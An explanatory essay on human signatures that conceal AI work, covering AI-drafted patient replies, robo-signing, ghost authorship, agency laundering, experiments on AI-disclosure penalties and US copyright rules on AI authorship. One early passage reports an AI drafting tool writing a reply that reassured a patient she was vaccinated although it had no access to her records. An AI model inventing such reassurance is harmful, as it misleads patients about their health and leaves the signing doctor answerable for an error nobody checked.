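# Human sign-off that hides AI work: authorship, licensing, medicine and law

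## What a human signature vouches for, and how it can hide AI work

Sign-off is a named person's formal approval of a piece of work, which makes that person answerable for it. Doctors sign letters and clinical notes, lawyers sign court filings, engineers seal drawings, and researchers put their names on papers. Institutions assign trust, pay, legal rights and blame according to the name. Generative AI, software that produces text or images on request, now does a growing share of the work under those names, often without any disclosure on the finished document.

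Doctors' replies to patients can hide AI work. MyChart, a portal through which patients write to their doctors, has a feature that drafts the replies. In September 2024, according to The New York Times' *That message from your doctor?* (2024), about 15,000 doctors and assistants at more than 150 health systems were using the feature, and officials at several of those systems acknowledged that they did not tell patients. Vinay Reddy, a family doctor at UNC Health, told the newspaper about one draft that, in Futurism's retelling, reassured a patient that she had received a hepatitis B vaccine, even though the software had never had access to her vaccination records.

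Futurism did not report whether anyone sent that draft. Suppose a doctor with forty messages waiting opens it, sees a warm, well-organized paragraph, and presses send. The patient receives it as a message from her doctor, and it is recorded as one. If she turns out to be unprotected, the record will point only to the doctor, who is responsible for the sentence but neither wrote nor checked it.

That glance was probably not typical of the early trials. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers studies published between 2023 and 2025, found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they sent. But clinicians are under pressure to check drafts quickly. Olsen (2026), in *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds*, reported that patient-written messages rose 153% between 2020 and 2025.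 Busy people also soon stop reading drafts closely when the drafts seldom need editing.

### Made, checked, answered for

A person who signs something may be claiming to have made it, to have checked it, or to take responsibility for it. The first two claims are reports about the past and can be false, while the third is a commitment that the signer makes true by signing. The doctor in the example is therefore responsible for the message she signed, but the patient also takes her name to mean that she wrote and checked it, and she did neither.

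For most of the history of signatures, nobody had much reason to distinguish between these, because making something requires some checking. Someone who writes "you have had the vaccine" must get that fact from somewhere. Secretaries and junior staff have always drafted for their seniors, but then at least one person had handled the facts and could explain where they came from, which may not be the case with an AI draft.

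Authorship rules in medical journals list separately the claims that a signature makes. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors sets four criteria for authorship: contributing to the research, drafting the manuscript, approving the final version, and being accountable for all of it. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023), concluded that a language model can arguably meet the criteria on contribution and drafting. A model might be prompted to give some form of "approval", they add, but not in the sense the committee intends, and it cannot be accountable at all. A model can therefore do much of the work for which only a person can be accountable, and either may skip checking it.

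Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, argues that having the last word on a work is not enough to make a person its author. A person can enter many prompts, generate many versions and pick the best one while still choosing mostly among options the system provided. On Cao's account, authorship depends on whether the person's own reasons shaped the work as it developed, and whether the person could have rejected the system's default direction and taken another. This is a philosopher's proposal about creative work, not a legal test, but by its standard pressing send did not make the sender the author of the vaccine message, because the sender only accepted the one option the system offered.

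"I checked this" can refer to nominal or substantive review. Nominal review is approval given without examining the substance of the work. In substantive review, a competent person examines the content and has the time and authority to change or reject it. A reviewer may lack any one of these: an excellent doctor may have only ten seconds, and a careful clerk with all afternoon may have no power to stop the letter. Attentive reading isn't always enough either. Nothing in the sentence about the vaccine looks wrong, so the doctor has to check the immunization record to catch the error.

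Omissions are a worse problem. *For the record*, a 2026 review of software that turns speech in the clinic into medical notes, reports that omissions are hard to spot because the reader must recognize what is absent. But it also reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% in notes produced by speech recognition. In simulations, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. A glance is short enough by comparison for the difference to matter, though how often real reviewers spend too little time would have to be measured.

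*AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, a 2026 opinion post on Futurium, a European Commission platform where users publish their own views, describes a hypothetical radiologist who signs off a thousand AI readings per shift. The signature makes the radiologist legally liable, but the thinking it is supposed to represent does not take place. This is an excellent description of nominal review. But the post is wrong to conclude, from invented citations filed by lawyers at one elite firm, that no review process built on human attention can work. One failure at a good firm shows that prestige is no substitute for checking, and the speech-recognition figures show that checking, when people do it, removes most of the serious errors.

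A short notice can state separately who wrote a message and who checked it. Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?* reports that UC San Diego Health tells patients that "part of this message was generated automatically" and that a named physician reviewed and edited it. The wording is the same however long the physician spent on the review. Medical Xpress (2024) described a message with a similar notice at the end, sent to Tom Detner, a 70-year-old patient in Denver. Detner thought the message "sounded exactly like" his doctor and was glad of the notice. Doctors using the tool that generated the message can delete the notice.

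Laundering of AI output occurs when AI work passes as human work because a person signed it, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. In the vaccine example, the hospital wanted to save its doctors time, the vendor supplied something it called a draft, the doctor thought a skim was enough, and the patient took the name at the bottom to mean what it usually means. Nobody meant to deceive her, but she was as misinformed as if somebody had.

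Defining "laundering" by its effect means that the term also covers harmless cases. A doctor who looks up every fact in an AI draft and then sends it without a notice has laundered it, because the patient is wrong about who wrote the message, even though the doctor did check it. Whether that matters depends on whether the reader was relying on the signer to have written the message or to have checked it, and some people hold that a responsible signer makes disclosure unnecessary altogether. The word "laundering" here therefore means that the work's origin was hidden, without judging the signer.

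### Signatures in bulk before AI

This problem is older than language models. During the American foreclosure crisis, Jeffrey Stephan, who led a document team at the lender GMAC Mortgage, testified that he had signed foreclosure papers without reading the files behind them. He signed about 10,000 a month, according to press accounts. Many were affidavits, in which he swore to personal knowledge of the loan. The practice became known as robo-signing. In *Federal National Mortgage Association v. Bradbury* (2011), Maine's highest court upheld a finding that GMAC had submitted one of these affidavits in bad faith.

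Robo-signed affidavits were often right about the debt. In their *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011), the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators sampled about 2,800 files at 14 mortgage servicers and found that the borrowers were seriously behind on their loans. The regulators also found affidavits whose signers had no personal knowledge of the contents. The failure to check the contents still mattered, because a signature is evidence about a document only to the extent that the signer would have refused to sign a bad one. Stephan signed everything, so his signature could not distinguish homeowners who owed the money from those who did not, and a court could not tell from an affidavit that he signed them all.

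A signature can mislead even when the signer has reviewed something. Philip Jackson, a lawyer and part-time general counsel to a collection agency, approved its form letters and general procedure but did not look at individual debtors' files. His mechanically reproduced signature went out on about a million letters a year. In *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that the letters were misleading under federal debt-collection law, because a lawyer's signature implies that the lawyer has formed an opinion about that debtor's case, and approving a template did not meet that standard. A hospital that tests its drafting software thoroughly and then releases the drafts without reviewing each one is in much the same position.

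The same court later accepted a law firm's mass-produced collection letter in *Greco v. Trauner, Cohen & Thomas* (2005) because it stated plainly that no attorney had personally reviewed the debtor's account. Without that disclaimer, the letterhead would have implied that an attorney had reviewed it.

Scientific bylines can also hide who did the work. A ghost author does substantial work on a paper but is not named on it, while a guest author is named without having done enough to qualify. *Guest Authorship and Ghostwriting in Publications Related to Rofecoxib* (Ross et al., 2008) used documents from lawsuits over a Merck painkiller to show how company employees and hired writing firms prepared manuscripts, and academics then took leading positions in the byline. The problem was not limited to Merck. *Honorary and Ghost Authorship in High Impact Biomedical Journals* (Wislar et al., 2011)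 surveyed authors in six leading journals and found guest authors, ghost authors or both on 21% of articles published in 2008.

The academics supplied the appearance of independence, and a person can lend their name this way repeatedly with very little effort. Human ghostwriting was limited because somebody had to pay the writers, the writers knew what they had done, and the emails and contracts eventually ended up in court. AI ghostwriting costs almost nothing and involves no writer who could later testify. Unless somebody keeps a record of what the software produced, a later investigator may find little evidence.

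### Blame, explanation and credit

Scholars have named several problems that arise when people and automated systems share work. Three of these terms come up often in arguments about sign-off and are sometimes used interchangeably, though they mean different things.

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the nearest human operator in a complex automated system absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. Two of them had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automation. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.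 American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft.

Elish observes that, for certification, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the failure is attributed to the pilot. Calling AI output a "draft" for a doctor to review has the same effect. Any error that reaches a patient then counts as an error of review, however many drafts the doctor had to get through.

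The comparison is imperfect because Elish writes about public perceptions of blame and expressly sets legal liability aside. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, where faulty software was blamed rather than the technicians, who had no way of knowing about the malfunction. A doctor with a draft on the screen is somewhere between the technicians and the pilots. The doctor could have opened the vaccination record but lacked the time, and somebody else may have decided how much time she had.

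Agency laundering is about explanation. In Rubel, Castro and Pham's *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019) the guiding example is a department chair who wants to abolish a subject, appoints a committee she knows will vote to abolish it, and then refers complaints to the committee. Their definition has five conditions. An agent launders its agency when it

1. is morally responsible for some domain,
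2. ensures that some other process, person or entity has a causal part in what happens there,
3. presents that other party's actions as neutral, reliable or the like,
4. thereby obscures the extent of its own causal part, and
5. as a result fails to account adequately for events for which it is responsible.

The fifth condition separates most sham cases from honest delegation. A chair who hands the decision to a committee because she believes in departmental democracy may get the same vote as the sham chair, but she has only delegated, and she can explain that honestly. The sham chair owes her colleagues reasons and has arranged things so that they won't think to ask for them.

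In the paper's main cases, a human institution hides behind a machine, as when the Houston school district fired teachers based on scores from proprietary software. With hidden AI work, the human's role obscures the machine's instead. Rubel and colleagues briefly raise this possibility when discussing a Wisconsin judge who sentenced Eric Loomis after seeing a risk score from a program called COMPAS, but who also gave independent reasons for the sentence. They suggest the judge may have been fitting reasons to the software's conclusion, in which case the judge's explanation would obscure the part COMPAS played. They do not count the case as agency laundering, because Wisconsin's supreme court made trial courts responsible for justifying their sentences on other grounds.

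So a doctor does not launder her agency merely by signing an AI draft, but the hospital might be laundering its own. The "other party" in the definition can be a person, such as the doctor. The hospital is responsible for what it sends to patients, places a doctor in the chain, and presents her review as reliable. If it also set a pace at which she could not review anything, her signature obscures the hospital's part in the error, and a patient who asks what went wrong will hear about the doctor. That would be agency laundering by the hospital, and it would also make the doctor a moral crumple zone. Rubel and colleagues think their definition allows for inadvertent laundering, though they leave open how much it matters morally.

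Unlike both of these ideas, the credit-blame asymmetry applies even when nothing has gone wrong and everyone knows that AI did the work. Porsdam Mann and colleagues start from the old idea that carelessness is enough to earn blame for a bad result, while credit for a good one takes some effort, talent or sacrifice. AI removes much of the effort but not the duty of care, so users can deserve full blame for harmful output and only partial credit for good output.

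Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024), tested whether the public shares this view of what people deserve, with 1,802 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Participants read about Robin, who produces a blog post, skims it and publishes it. Depending on the version, Robin used a standard language model, a model trained on Robin's own earlier writing, or no AI. The post turned out either helpful or harmful, and participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100.

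For a helpful post, using the standard model lowered Robin's credit by about 25 points in the United States, 19 in the United Kingdom and 12 in China, compared with using no AI. A programming error spoiled the no-AI condition in Singapore. With the personalized model, the loss was smaller and no longer statistically significant, which suggests that people were looking for Robin's own past effort in the post. For a harmful post, AI use added about 11 points of blame in the United Kingdom and made no significant difference in the United States or China.

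These are lay judgments about an invented blogger, and a licensing board may reason differently. The experiment varied who produced the post, but Robin only skims it in every version, including the one without AI, so the results don't show whether a thorough review would have restored the credit. In this scenario, admitting to AI use would have reduced Robin's credit without reducing the blame. Earp and colleagues warn that this could discourage people from acknowledging that they used AI.

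## Working out who gains by hiding AI use

Anyone in the position of Robin, the blogger in that experiment, has a reason to keep quiet about using AI. A short calculation shows how strong that reason is and what could outweigh it.

### When hiding pays

Take a freelance designer who has made a poster largely with an image generator and is about to send it to a client. Whether she does better by mentioning the AI or by leaving it out depends on four quantities:

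- *d*, the disclosure penalty: the trust, credit or income she loses by admitting that she used AI
- *b*, the gain she makes only if the work counts as human, such as a copyright or a fee that depends on a person having done it
- *p*, the chance that somebody exposes her if she hides the AI
- *e*, the exposure penalty: everything she loses if that happens, from the client's trust to a refund or a professional sanction

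If she discloses, she loses *d*. If she hides the AI, she gains *b* but has a chance *p* of losing *e*, so on average she comes out at *b* − *p* × *e*. Hiding therefore pays when

*d* + *b* > *p* × *e*

Suppose *d* is 10, *b* is 0 and *e* is 40, in hundreds of dollars. Disclosure costs her 10 for certain, and hiding costs her 40 if somebody finds out, so she gains by hiding when *p* is below 10/40, or 25%. Now suppose the client pays an extra 20 for human artwork. The left side rises to 30, and she gains by hiding when *p* is below 30/40, or 75%. If the chance of exposure is 50%, she does better by disclosing in the first case and by hiding in the second.

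In the second case, her total loss stays at 40. If she also had to return the premium of 20, *e* would be 60 and she could expect to gain by hiding only while *p* was below 50%. But the risk of exposure deters her only if exposure would leave her worse off than honesty, and taking back the premium doesn't do that by itself. If exposure merely left her where honesty would have, without the premium and 10 worse off, *e* would be 30 and she could expect to gain by hiding unless exposure was certain.

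This is a calculation about self-interest, and many people never make it. Some disclose their AI use because they think they should, even if it hurts them. Others say nothing out of habit, because they have misread the rules, or because they don't know their word processor includes AI. Those who do weigh the consequences have to rely on their own estimate of the penalties, which may be wrong.

The calculation also covers only one document. Someone who hides AI use in fifty documents, each with a 2% chance of exposure, has about a 64% chance of being found out at least once, and the first discovery may lead people to check the other forty-nine. The loss may also fall on someone other than the person who decided to hide the AI use. A health system that leaves the AI notice off its messages avoids the disclosure penalty, but if a patient finds out, the doctor whose name is on the message may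 bear much of the loss.

### What admitting it costs

Much of the evidence on *d* comes from Schilke and Reimann's *The transparency dilemma* (2025), which reports 13 experiments. Participants rated their trust in people and organizations that did or did not disclose AI use, and disclosure lowered trust in all 13. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports more than 5,000 participants in total and gives three of the effects. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned the professor graded with AI, investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed AI use 20% less.

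In EGADE's *I Use AI at Work*, an account for a business school's website, Schilke and Reimann say they also found the penalty among people who knew more about the work, including legal analysts and hiring managers, and for tasks as different as routine emails and tax refund estimates.

These are ratings, so a designer whom clients trust 20% less will not necessarily earn 20% less. She may lose nothing if the client likes the poster, or lose the whole job if the client liked a rival almost as much.

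Schilke and Reimann found that softer wording did not remove the penalty for disclosing AI use. Trust still fell when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the work, and even when it said that a person had reviewed the AI's output.

Disclosing AI use also reduced trust when disclosure was compulsory, although people can learn little about someone from an admission that everybody has to make. Trust fell even when participants already knew that AI was involved.

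Schilke and Reimann explain the effect in terms of legitimacy, people's sense that someone is doing a job in the accepted way. Clients expect a designer to use her own skill and judgment, and disclosing AI use draws their attention to the fact that she worked differently. Three of the experiments supported this explanation, and a general dislike of algorithms could not fully explain the effect.

Trust fell even further when a third party revealed the AI use, for instance after running the work through an AI detector. So *e* is larger than *d* even before any refund or sanction. But when *b* is zero, hiding is still the better choice while *p* is below *d*/*e*. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure does, the break-even chance is 50%, and if it reduces trust by a quarter more, the break-even chance is 80%. A designer whose clients seldom check likely faces a chance of exposure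 below both figures.

People known to use AI can also be judged less competent. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, had 1,026 engineers evaluate a piece of Python code. All of them saw the same code, but it was described as written by a man or a woman, with or without AI. The AI label lowered the author's competence rating by 9%. Çıtak (2025), in *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools*, gives the scores as 6.80 without AI and 6.18 with it, on an 11-point scale. Ratings of the code itself hardly changed.

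They marked women down about twice as much as men, by 0.83 points compared with 0.41. This may be because, as *Unequal causes and consequences of AI use* argues, when a stereotype already casts someone as less able, observers more readily suspect that person of using AI to cover for a lack of ability. If so, obeying the same disclosure rule harms some people more than others, and those it harms most have the strongest reason to hide their AI use.

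Getting help from a colleague seems to harm an employee's reputation less than using AI. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) cites research in which observers judged employees who used AI help to be less competent, less motivated and less hireable than those who relied on human help. So at least part of the penalty is for using AI rather than for getting help.

Some engineers did without the AI, an option the calculation leaves out. The same research team asked 919 engineers whether their managers would think less of their coding ability for using it. According to Çıtak, 61% of those who expected almost no penalty had adopted the company's AI coding assistant, compared with 33% of those who expected a large one. Most engineers expected little penalty, with an average answer below 2 on a scale from 1 to 7.

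### Colleagues who use AI themselves

The competence penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI, who rated the author's competence 0.90 points lower. Reviewers who had adopted it applied almost no penalty. After a year, only 41% of engineers at that company had used the assistant even once, so an engineer who admitted using it was likely to face a reviewer who had not.

*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test at Microsoft, where 97.8% of the participants used AI to write code. Each of 447 engineers reviewed four pieces of code. They learned whether the author had used AI from a sentence in the commit message, the short note that describes a change to the code. This disclosure made no detectable difference to their ratings of the author's competence or of the code. The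 estimated effect on competence ratings was −0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to +0.06. The earlier penalty would have been about −0.28 in the same units, well outside that range.

The two experiments conflict less than their headlines suggest. Butler and colleagues give the earlier penalty as 0.46 standard deviations among non-adopters and 0.02 among adopters. In a group with 97.8% adopters, the average penalty would be about 0.03, too small to detect in the Microsoft experiment.

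One reason for caution about the null result is that the AI sentence appeared only in the commit message, and the researchers did not test whether each reviewer had noticed it. Some had, because 28 of the 238 written comments on AI-labeled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 on the rest. But reviewers who missed the sentence could not have penalized anyone for it. Another reason is that most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools. On the other hand, the same reviewers rated identical code as worse when its author had a junior title, so labels could affect their ratings, although the title was easier to see because it was in a header that stayed on the screen.

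The penalty may not vanish as more people use AI. Schilke and Reimann found that neither familiarity with AI nor frequent use of it reduced the loss of trust, though a favorable attitude to technology and a belief that AI is accurate did. So the adopters in the first code-review experiment may have been lenient because of the attitudes that led them to adopt AI. If so, giving everyone else the assistant would not have made them lenient too.

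That explanation works less well at Microsoft, where nearly everyone used AI and the users can't all have been enthusiasts. The workplace norm is a more likely explanation there. Using AI for one's own emails doesn't make it the accepted way for a professor to grade essays, but an engineer who writes code with AI every day, among colleagues who do the same, has little reason to see it as a departure from how the job is done. Schilke and Reimann's own account of legitimacy would predict this. *Inspired or entitled?* adds that once AI tools are standard, observers learn less about people from knowing who uses them.

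If *d* and *b* are both zero, the left side of the inequality is zero, and nobody gains by hiding AI use when there is any real chance of exposure. An engineer at Microsoft may be close to that position, but an engineer who writes the same code with the same tool at a firm where most colleagues avoid AI is not.

### How much the AI did, and how much the notice tells

Most of these experiments compared AI use with none, but real disclosures cover everything from spelling corrections to whole papers. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) took 150 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that requires a statement of AI use, and varied only that statement. The disclosed use ranged from none, to help with writing, coding and research, to an AI agent that had planned and run the experiments, to an AI that had done everything. Six AI systems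 then reviewed the papers.

Disclosing AI help with writing, code or research did not significantly change any system's ratings, compared with the same papers carrying a statement of no AI use. The agent statement significantly lowered ratings in three of the six systems, by 0.1 to 0.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, even though it included that the authors had reviewed each step and took responsibility. Crediting AI with everything lowered ratings in all six, by 0.2 to more than 4 points. Part of this drop may be because that statement was the only one disclosing AI use that left out the authors' acceptance of responsibility.

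Losing half a point can get a paper near the cutoff rejected. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that used a single AI reviewer and accepted the 27.4% of papers it rated highest, with one paper at a time disclosing an agent. In the settings where the rating penalty was significant, the share of accepted papers that lost their place was 8 to 18 percentage points higher with disclosure than with a second review alone. The designer with a close rival is in the same position, because what she loses by disclosing depends less on how far her rating drops than on how close behind her the rival is.

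These reviewers were AI systems, and Leysen and colleagues know of no study testing whether an AI-use statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating of a paper. But AI reviews are already becoming part of conference decisions, so authors have reason to care how an AI system responds to their statements.

The amount of detail in a notice can also matter. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) gave people short news articles with no notice, a one-line notice or a detailed one. The detailed notices described what the AI had done, said that human editors had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors. After articles with no notice, 50% of readers said they would subscribe to the outlet, compared with 44% after a one-line notice and 28% after a detailed one. Trust scores for lifestyle articles also fell with the detailed notice, but those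 for political articles hardly changed.

The analysis covered only 34 people, and all of them read the articles without a notice first, so some of the decline may come from fatigue or boredom. But the group that saw one-line notices read in the same order and declined much less. The readers did not dislike being told, and when shown both kinds of notice, 22 of the 34 preferred the detailed one, even though that kind had put readers off subscribing.

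A publisher that reads these results cynically will choose the vague notice. It loses the publisher almost no trust, so *d* is close to zero, and if somebody later complains, the publisher can say that it disclosed its AI use, which may lower *e* too. Researchers have the same option. Leysen and colleagues found statements saying that AI helped to "assist with writing this paper", which could mean fixing commas or drafting the argument. Where a candid statement would hurt them much more than a vague one, authors may well understate the AI's part rather than hide it altogether.

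### What silence looks like to the reader

In one experiment, trust rose when readers learned about the AI. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed 69 people, nearly all with a good knowledge of language models, three kinds of abstract for machine-learning papers: written by people, written by people and edited by a model, or generated entirely by a model. They told half the participants which was which. The rest had to guess and did no better than chance, with 35 right answers out of 98.

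On a scale from −2 to +2, average trust in the edited abstracts was 0.28 among participants who guessed the source and 0.83 among those who knew it. For the human abstracts, the averages were 0.38 and 0.78. Knowing the source made almost no difference for the fully generated abstracts (0.51 and 0.54). Participants who knew the source also chose the edited version most often.

The guessers' low scores probably explain much of this. The researchers had asked them how likely it was that a model had been involved, so they read every abstract with suspicion, including the human ones. Most disclosure experiments compare work labeled as AI-assisted with work that either has no label, which participants presumably take to be human, or is labeled as made without AI. Disclosing AI use then gives up the advantage of seeming human. Readers who are already suspicious don't give unlabeled work that advantage,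 and an honest label can reassure them.

This adds a loss from suspicion, *s*, to the side of hiding. Hiding is now worthwhile only when *d* + *b* is greater than *p* × *e* + *s*. With *d* at 10, *b* at 0 and *e* at 40, an *s* of 6 lowers the break-even chance of exposure from 25% to 10%. But people who used no AI also come under suspicion, and they have nothing to disclose. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes research showing that distrust of AI-written text appears in mixed settings, where readers believe that some of the content is AI-generated and some is not, and gives Amazon's bookstore as an example. A novelist there who wrote every word may still suffer this loss.

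Participants also rated different things. Schilke and Reimann asked about trust in a person or firm, Acar and colleagues about a coder's competence, and Akpinar and colleagues about an abstract and the research behind it. Readers might accept an edited abstract and still think less of its author, just as the engineers accepted the code but rated the coder as less competent. The first two papers are the most useful to people deciding whether to disclose AI use under their own names, because their reputations are at stake as well as their work.

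### Why people say they keep quiet

Interviews and surveys repeatedly find that people fear a penalty for disclosing AI use. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) asked people about recent work they had done with AI. Several feared that a plain label would erase their own contribution. One worried that others would react "as if I don't think for myself", and another would "probably be ashamed to admit using the tools". Some would tell colleagues but not clients. The sample was small (52 complete responses), and most respondents were heavy AI users whom the researchers reached through their own networks. If even heavy users feel the stigma, it probably isn't confined to people who dislike AI.

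One respondent was proud of the result but still felt a need to be careful about mentioning AI. Others were keen to disclose it, including one who said that not doing so would mean "taking way more credit than I deserve". The inequality has no term for this wish to avoid undeserved credit.

Disclosing AI use can feel unpleasant. Authors who disclosed their AI use reported shame or unease in research that *AI Disclosure with DAISY* reviews, and students who felt guiltier about AI were less willing to report using it. A survey cited in *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* found that looking lazy is among employees' main worries about AI. These feelings add to *d* even if no client or colleague would have minded.

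Many people stay silent because they don't think they have anything to disclose. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary disclosure was for 21 research tasks, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 2.95, near the midpoint. Respondents thought disclosure was usually necessary when AI had generated synthetic data or proposed hypotheses, and rarely necessary when it had formatted references or made a paper more readable. They also thought it was less necessary when a person had done most of the work and checked the AI's output closely.

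So a researcher who supervised the AI carefully may in good conscience not disclose its use, even where the rules call for disclosure. In a survey of 777 researchers by Yusuf and colleagues (2025), which Mohapatra and Pruthi cite, respondents' reasons for not disclosing AI use included having judged it appropriate themselves and seeing AI as a normal tool. This complicates the hopeful reading of the Microsoft experiment, because when everybody uses AI, admitting it carries a smaller penalty but also seems less necessary.

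Avi Staiman, who runs a company that edits and translates academic papers, has trained more than 30,000 researchers in the use of AI and often asks them why they don't declare it to journals. The first reason Staiman gives in The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, is fear, because a paper passes through several editors and reviewers, and any one of them who dislikes AI could recommend rejection. Researchers also told Staiman that the rules were unclear, that reporting took too long, and that journals rarely checked. Some had not realized that their ordinary software used AI. One early-career researcher reported AI use only for tasks that he could not have done himself.

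This is one trainer's impression rather than a survey, and the company sells services to the same researchers. But the list suggests that even if a journal removed the penalty entirely, many people would still not disclose their AI use, because they found the form confusing or didn't know they had used AI.

*Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024), which analyzed 125 self-reported cases, distinguishes people who don't mention AI but would be honest if asked from people who actively conceal it. For the first group, the chance of exposure, *p*, is largely the chance that somebody asks. The second group can try to lower it. Staiman's company has seen a surge in requests to remove the traces of AI from texts that authors wrote or translated with it. Some of those authors are paying to lower *p* because they fear failing a detection test.

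## Finding the rights, licences and fees that depend on human work

The designer with the AI-generated poster had more reason to hide the AI when her client paid extra for human art. Laws and professional rules create many similar rewards for human work. Finding them means checking each rule for what the signer gains, what a person must have done to earn it, and what the institution inspects before granting it. A building department, for example, issues permits for drawings that carry an engineer's seal. The engineer must have directed the design to seal them lawfully, but the department may see little more than the seal. If nobody checks that the required work was done, a signer can get the reward without doing it.

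Some rules reward people for making something, some for supervising it, and some for spending time on it. Doing one of these well doesn't earn the reward for another.

### Copyright rewards making, not checking

In the United States, a copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and it protects only what a human created. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot to write a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The user picks the subject and style, but the software determines the rhymes and the words in each line, so copyright does not protect the poem. The Office compares the prompt to instructions to a commissioned artist.

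Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, challenged the requirement by applying to register a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" and naming his own program, the Creativity Machine, as its sole author. The Office refused, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). The judges pointed out that the Copyright Act measures protection by the author's lifetime, gives certain rights to the author's surviving spouse and children, and requires the owner's signature to transfer a copyright. A machine has no lifetime, family or signature. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to review the decision on March 2, 2026.

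Thaler's application failed because he was open about the machine. He later argued that he was the author, since he had built and used the program, but the court would not consider this because he had not raised it with the Office. JD Supra's *D.C. Circuit Holds that AI-Generated Artwork is Ineligible for Copyright Protection* notes that the ruling therefore leaves open how much human involvement is enough. If Thaler had named himself as the author and left out the machine, he might well have received a certificate, because the Office handles about half a million applications a year and relies on what applicants tell it.

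In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office concludes that prompts alone do not give a user enough control to be an author, at least with current tools. The Office says people can still own what they add, such as a creative arrangement of AI images, substantial edits to one, or a drawing of their own that remains visible in the output. It also says that using AI as an aid does not weaken a copyright claim. It registered a song by Randy Travis, a country singer who has limited speech after a stroke, because the software had turned another singer's performance into Travis's voice rather than generating the expression.

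Under these rules, an editor who verifies every fact in an AI-generated guidebook but changes none of the wording has no copyright in the text, even though the review was substantive. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) applies the same reasoning to Jason Allen, who used the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*. Allen entered prompts, picked a favorite from the results and revised it in Photoshop. The Office argues that neither the effort he put into the prompts nor his choice among the results made him the author of the image Midjourney generated. Its argument is close to Cao's view that having the final say is not enough for authorship.

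Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) reports that Allen's case was still before a federal court in Colorado in July. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) reports that another applicant, Ankit Sahni, sued in May over a similar refusal. So American courts have decided that a machine cannot be an author, but they have not decided how much a person must add to its output.

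### What happens to a registration that hides AI

An applicant must tell the Office about any AI-generated material that is more than trivial. The form has one field for describing what the human author created and another for excluding what the AI generated. The exclusion can be a single phrase and doesn't affect the rest of the claim. The Office says that it has registered thousands of works made with AI, and that Allen could probably have registered his too if he had excluded the Midjourney image.

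He had not mentioned AI in his application. According to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*, the Office already knew about the picture because it had won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. The Office registered Kris Kashtanova's comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* before learning from social media that Midjourney had generated the images. It then canceled the certificate and issued a narrower one covering the text and the arrangement of words and pictures. Both artists had attracted publicity. An examiner would be much less likely to notice an obscure designer's poster.

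The risk rises when the owner goes to court. Suppose the designer registers her poster as entirely her own work, although an image generator produced the background, and then sues a shop for copying it. If the shop alleges that she knowingly gave inaccurate information, the judge must ask the head of the Copyright Office whether the truth would have led to a refusal. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Filings Under Section 411* lists replies to such requests as recent as April 2026. If the Office would have refused, and the judge finds that the designer knew the information was inaccurate, the court can disregard the registration. The law firm Finnegan points out that a deliberate lie about a material fact is also a crime.

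She still owns the copyright in her lettering and layout, because copyright begins when a work is created, not when the Office registers it. But an American owner generally needs a registration to sue, so she would have to file again. She might also lose statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of financial loss, but usually only if the work was registered before the infringement. An honest registration would have kept them available. Being caught hiding the AI work can therefore leave her worse off than disclosing it would have, which is the condition for deterrence in the hide-or-disclose calculation.

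Suing over AI can also expose the plaintiff's own use of it. When Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued Midjourney for copyright infringement, a judge ordered the studios to produce some data on their own AI use but rejected Midjourney's broader requests, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. An owner who never sues faces much less risk of exposure and can still show the certificate to a buyer.
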